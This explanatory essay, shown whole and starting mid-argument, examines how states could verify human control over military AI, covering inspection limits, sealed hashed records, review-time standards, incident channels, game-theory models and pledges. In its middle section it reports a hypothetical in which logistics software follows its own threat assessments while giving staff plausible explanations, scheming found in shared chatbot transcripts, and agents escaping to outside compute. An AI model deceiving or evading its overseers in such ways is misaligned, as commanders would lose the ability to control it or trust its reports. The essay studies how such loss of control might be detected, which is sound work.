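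Requiring human approval is easier to defend as a rule for one company and one kind of AI. A supplier can write into a contract that its model must not launch attacks without a person's approval, but it could much less easily monitor how carefully officers work inside a classified system. Human approval also leaves a chance to catch an error late, as officials did with the Chinese ship.

A general-purpose language model is also hard to control in advance. Wood's conditions require users to know a weapon's weaknesses and foresee what it will do. This is feasible for a device that recognises tanks by their sound and shape, but much harder for a model that can interpret almost any kind of information. Someone could therefore accept Wood's argument about the anti-tank weapon and still think Anthropic was right to refuse.

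## What could an agreement require beyond a human's presence, and could it be checked?

An agreement could require more than a person's presence, such as a minimum review time or a sealed record of each approval. Other governments would have trouble checking compliance, because most of the evidence is on screens inside a military headquarters. From outside, a strike on a target that an officer studied for an hour can look the same as one in which the drone chose its target alone.

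### Why missiles are easier to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no comparable test that experts everywhere would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones.

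Human control is especially hard to inspect because the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that only the software differs, and that armed forces would consider inspecting it far too intrusive. Even if they allowed an inspection, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. A state has to build more missiles to exceed a missile limit, whereas autonomy might be "just a setting", as Kallenborn (2025) puts it in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*.

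*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) considers four ways to verify limits on military AI: inspecting systems, restricting physical features such as size and range, regulating behaviour that other states can observe, and controlling computer chips. Software updates undermine inspections and can change a system's behaviour. Rivals cannot see some uses, such as AI in nuclear command. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), controls on chips may miss narrow military uses because small-scale AI often suffices for them. Physical limits are the hardest to evade, but they can ban too much. To prevent autonomous swarms of small drones, for example, states might have to give up all small armed drones. Altmann thinks it is too late to ban armed drones altogether, since about 40 countries already have them.

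Decision-support systems are even harder to check, because a bomb carries no trace of how someone chose its target. Outsiders can sometimes calculate an upper limit on review time. If a force strikes 1,000 targets a day and has 20 reviewers working eight hours each, the reviewers can average at most 9.6 minutes per target. Outsiders can use this calculation to identify a force with too few reviewers, but not to tell whether a larger team used its time well.

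*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether public information could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, it concludes that such information could help, particularly in detecting an AI agent that escapes and acquires outside computing resources. Loss of control is harder to detect in an authorised system inside an institution. In the paper's hypothetical example, a defence ministry's logistics software spends six months rerouting supplies according to its own threat assessments while giving staff plausible explanations. Procurement records might show a change, but only insiders could tell whether the software had departed from commanders' intentions.

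Nominal review would be harder still to detect, because the software may be doing exactly what commanders want. The paper's best example of detection from public sources is a project that found 698 credible incidents of AI scheming in more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly. Bollinger and colleagues treat public sources as a complement to inside access, and an agreement on human review would depend even more on that access, because target reviewers do not share their transcripts.

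### Five obligations compared

States could write at least five kinds of obligation into an agreement.

| Obligation | What it would fix | Who could check it | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a class of weapons | Which weapons a state may have or use | Rivals and investigators, from wreckage and behaviour in combat | Add the banned function in an update, or have an officer approve targets without checking |
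| Limits on scale, area and duration | How much damage a mistaken or faulty system can do | Rivals, if the limit is physical | Change limits set in software, or launch more weapons |
| Standards for reviewers' time and training | Whether reviewers have a fair chance to catch errors | Mainly auditors with access to the force | Let reviewers wait out the minimum time, or suspend the standard in combat |
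| Records for later investigation | Whether investigators can reconstruct a decision | An international body, months later | Leave attacks out or stage approvals |
| Incident reports and crisis channels | How soon other states learn of a dangerous mistake | Other states, if they can see the incident | Define "incident" narrowly, report late or ignore calls |

Bans work best when states can easily tell what is prohibited. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, found with Lamberth that simple rules such as "no gas" were more effective than ambiguous ones. The ICRC (2026) proposes a fairly simple ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Wreckage could provide some evidence of violations. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands very probably attacked autonomously, while one without an AI chip probably did not. If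 a drone has both a radio and a chip, investigators would have to look for other clues, such as reactions too fast for a person. Advanced military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Limits on area and duration are easier to check if they depend on hardware. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes can't search for three hours, whatever software it runs. A state could fit larger tanks, but it would have to alter every drone, and inspectors might notice. A cap on the number of targets that decision-support software may propose would be much harder to check. Rivals can use satellite images to help count damaged buildings, but not to tell which ones the software had recommended.

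Standards for reviewers address nominal review most directly but are among the hardest to verify from outside. British guidance from 2024 proposes certifying operators and having third parties audit military AI, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). The paper adds that any standard of oversight needs tests of how people behave when using the system. Standards also have to be practical in combat. Scharre and Lamberth cite early twentieth-century limits on how navies could use submarines, which states at first followed in wartime but abandoned when compliance proved too difficult. A five-minute minimum for every target could fail in the same way unless it exempted missile defence.

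Incident reporting is less intrusive. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Most of the examples experts gave VOA were runaway AI agents and cyberattacks. A military channel would also have to cover mistaken strikes and false intelligence.

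Rivals have used such arrangements before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, a precedent CNAS (2021) cites. But a channel helps only if someone answers. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and that contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed to restore it. A call before US forces prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026 might have exposed the chatbot's mistake. Officials might not have made the call, though, because it might also have revealed that the United States was intercepting communications.

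### Sealed records

In 2013 Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed checking human control after an attack instead of certifying a weapon beforehand. Under their scheme, the control station of a remotely operated weapon records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fires. The armed force keeps both records.

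A computer also turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. An international body collects the codes. Perhaps months later, when the information should be of little use to an enemy, the body asks for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. If a record still produces the same code, nobody has altered it since the body collected the code.

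In a large campaign, inspectors could check a random sample of the recorded approvals instead of all of them. Suppose an agreement sets a minimum review time and 5% of the approvals break it. A random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only 1% broke the rule, inspectors would need about 300 records for the same chance.

A matching code proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was genuine in the first place. A state could stage approvals or leave some attacks out. Witnesses and independent monitors could help find the omitted attacks. ICRAC (2018) notes that non-governmental organisations already do much of the monitoring of the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating systematically.

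The scheme also requires a working link between operator and weapon as part of the proof of human control. A drone that completes its attack after jamming cuts the link would fail that test, even if a person had chosen the target. States that expect heavy jamming would probably reject the rule or demand an exception, which would cover many of the attacks that are hardest to supervise.

Altmann's proposal covers uncrewed weapons, but armed forces could seal the logs of decision-support software in the same way. The logs would show when a recommendation appeared, which evidence the reviewer opened, and when they approved or refused the recommendation. Inspectors could then calculate review times and refusal rates. They couldn't tell from these whether the reviewer was thinking, so they could ask for sealed results from tests with planted errors. A state could still cheat by making those errors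 easy to spot, so inspectors would need to examine the test cases too.

### Why states resist

Evidence that reviewers are doing well can also reveal the software's weaknesses to an enemy. As in the earlier example, anyone who knows how often reviewers reject planted errors, planted valid targets and real recommendations can calculate the software's error rate. The types of error in the test might reveal more. A state would therefore be more likely to accept an inspector's certificate that its reviewers' detection rate was above an agreed minimum than to publish the figures.

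Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off the main reason arms control is so rare. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how each side's concerns can increase the other's. A state that fears spying restricts inspectors, which leaves its rival in doubt, and the rival then demands more access.

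Daley also shows that how much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

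Governments also worry about losing speed. Altmann, who favours a ban, accepts that an autonomous weapon can react in a fraction of a second, and that waiting for a person when fighting an equally capable enemy could mean losing the target or one's own weapons. He adds that the delay matters little against a much weaker enemy. A state bombing a weaker enemy from the air therefore has a weak military justification for 20-second reviews.

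Governments may see even agreeing on a definition as risky, because it could later restrict their forces, as The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) explains. Some would also rather have an advantage than equal restraint. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the Trump administration promises that the United States will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

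### The prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the February 2026 summit in Spain that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). They want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep careful human review or drop it for speed. The numbers are illustrative scores for how good each outcome is for each state, with A's score first.

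| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A scores one point more by dropping review, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and score two points each, when keeping it would have given them three each.

States make this choice repeatedly, which can change the result. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity. Suppose two states choose once a year, and each will drop review permanently if it discovers that the other has. Compared with continued cooperation, a state that cheats gains a point each year until its rival finds out, then loses a point each year after that. If discovery takes one year, cooperation can last as long as each state values the next year's score at least 50% as much as this year's. If discovery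 takes four years, that figure rises to 84%. If the rival never finds out, cheating always gives the higher score. In a war, leaders may care much less about the years ahead.

The scores may be wrong. They are based on the assumption that dropping review gives a military advantage, but armies are also harmed by their own mistakes, such as Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. If such mistakes lower a state's score by more than one point, it does better to keep review whatever its rival does. This seems more realistic than the original table for many planned strikes, though probably not for missile defence.

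In another version, both states most want mutual restraint, because they fear that two fast, automated forces could start a war by accident. Neither would gain by dropping human review first, but each might do so if it expected the other to. A hotline or even a simple pledge could help, because the states need reassurance more than protection against cheating. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states should insist that their adversaries keep human control, because the alternative could be more dangerous for everyone. According to Argüello (2026), nuclear cooperation has often depended less on trust than on converging security interests.

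The model also leaves out differences between states. A country with a lead in military AI may want different terms from one trying to catch up, even if both would prefer some deal to none. States also don't have to make one choice for all weapons, and could keep careful review for attacks on buildings while allowing automatic fire against missiles. The dilemma can explain why a government abandons careful review but does not justify doing so, because a rival's violations do not release a state from its duty under IHL to protect civilians.

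### What vague pledges can do

Agreements with no way of checking compliance are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Some agreements without formal inspections have still worked. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban on permanently blinding lasers a remarkable success so far. States have also held back from using some weapons, including neutron bombs, without any formal agreement.

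These precedents are less encouraging for human control than they seem. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international disapproval does. An army can see that its enemy has used gas and retaliate, but it usually can't tell whether enemy officers have stopped reading target files.

The best argument for vague pledges is that rivals will sign them. SIPRI records that after more than ten years of discussion, the expert group in Geneva had agreed on only a few core principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons. More specific texts seem to attract fewer states. RSIS (2026) reports that more than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 summit's document on military AI, while 40 had endorsed the 2026 one by late February 2026. A UN researcher who advised on the 2026 text told Reuters that some governments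 were uneasy about its more concrete policies. Tension between the United States and Europe also discouraged some countries, so the wording explains only part of the fall.

A pledge can also become a norm that outlasts the leaders who made it. China's account of the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats this as an echo of the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. The echo is only modest evidence of a norm, because repeating a phrase is easy. The article describes the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since neither has any means of verification or enforcement.

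Pledges make it easier for critics to hold governments to account, because they can compare what a government does with what it promised. This works best when a pledge is specific enough for critics to tell whether it has been broken. When UN investigators judged the Minab strike, they relied on the legal duty to verify targets. A pledge that a human would make the decision would not have helped them, since by all accounts humans did make it.

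Pledges can give false assurance. A government can truthfully say that a person approved every strike, and the public may take this to mean that someone checked each one. Pledges could also reinforce the norm that Bode and Watts see in air defence, that a minimal human role is acceptable.

It is harder to establish whether pledges displace stronger rules. GIGA calls voluntary measures, including the US Political Declaration, "clearly insufficient" without treaty duties and verification, but that does not prove that the pledges prevented a treaty. Without them, states that reject binding rules might have accepted nothing at all. The harm from delay is clearer. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its partners warned before the November conference that autonomous weapons could become an established part of military practice before states negotiate a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth find that states give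 up weapons less readily once their forces depend on them.

States that want more can also negotiate outside the CCW. In 2007 a group frustrated by its consensus rule began separate talks on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and majority voting. Wan and colleagues report that 111 states signed the resulting treaty and argue that it made using the weapons more damaging to a country's reputation. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard, but at first it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced systems.

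Governments that will not accept inspections could still make more specific pledges, such as promising to publish the share of proposed targets their reviewers refused each year. Unlike the full test results, this figure alone would not reveal how often the software is wrong. Rivals could not confirm the figure, but a government whose reviewers refused almost nothing would have to admit it, lie or break its promise to publish.
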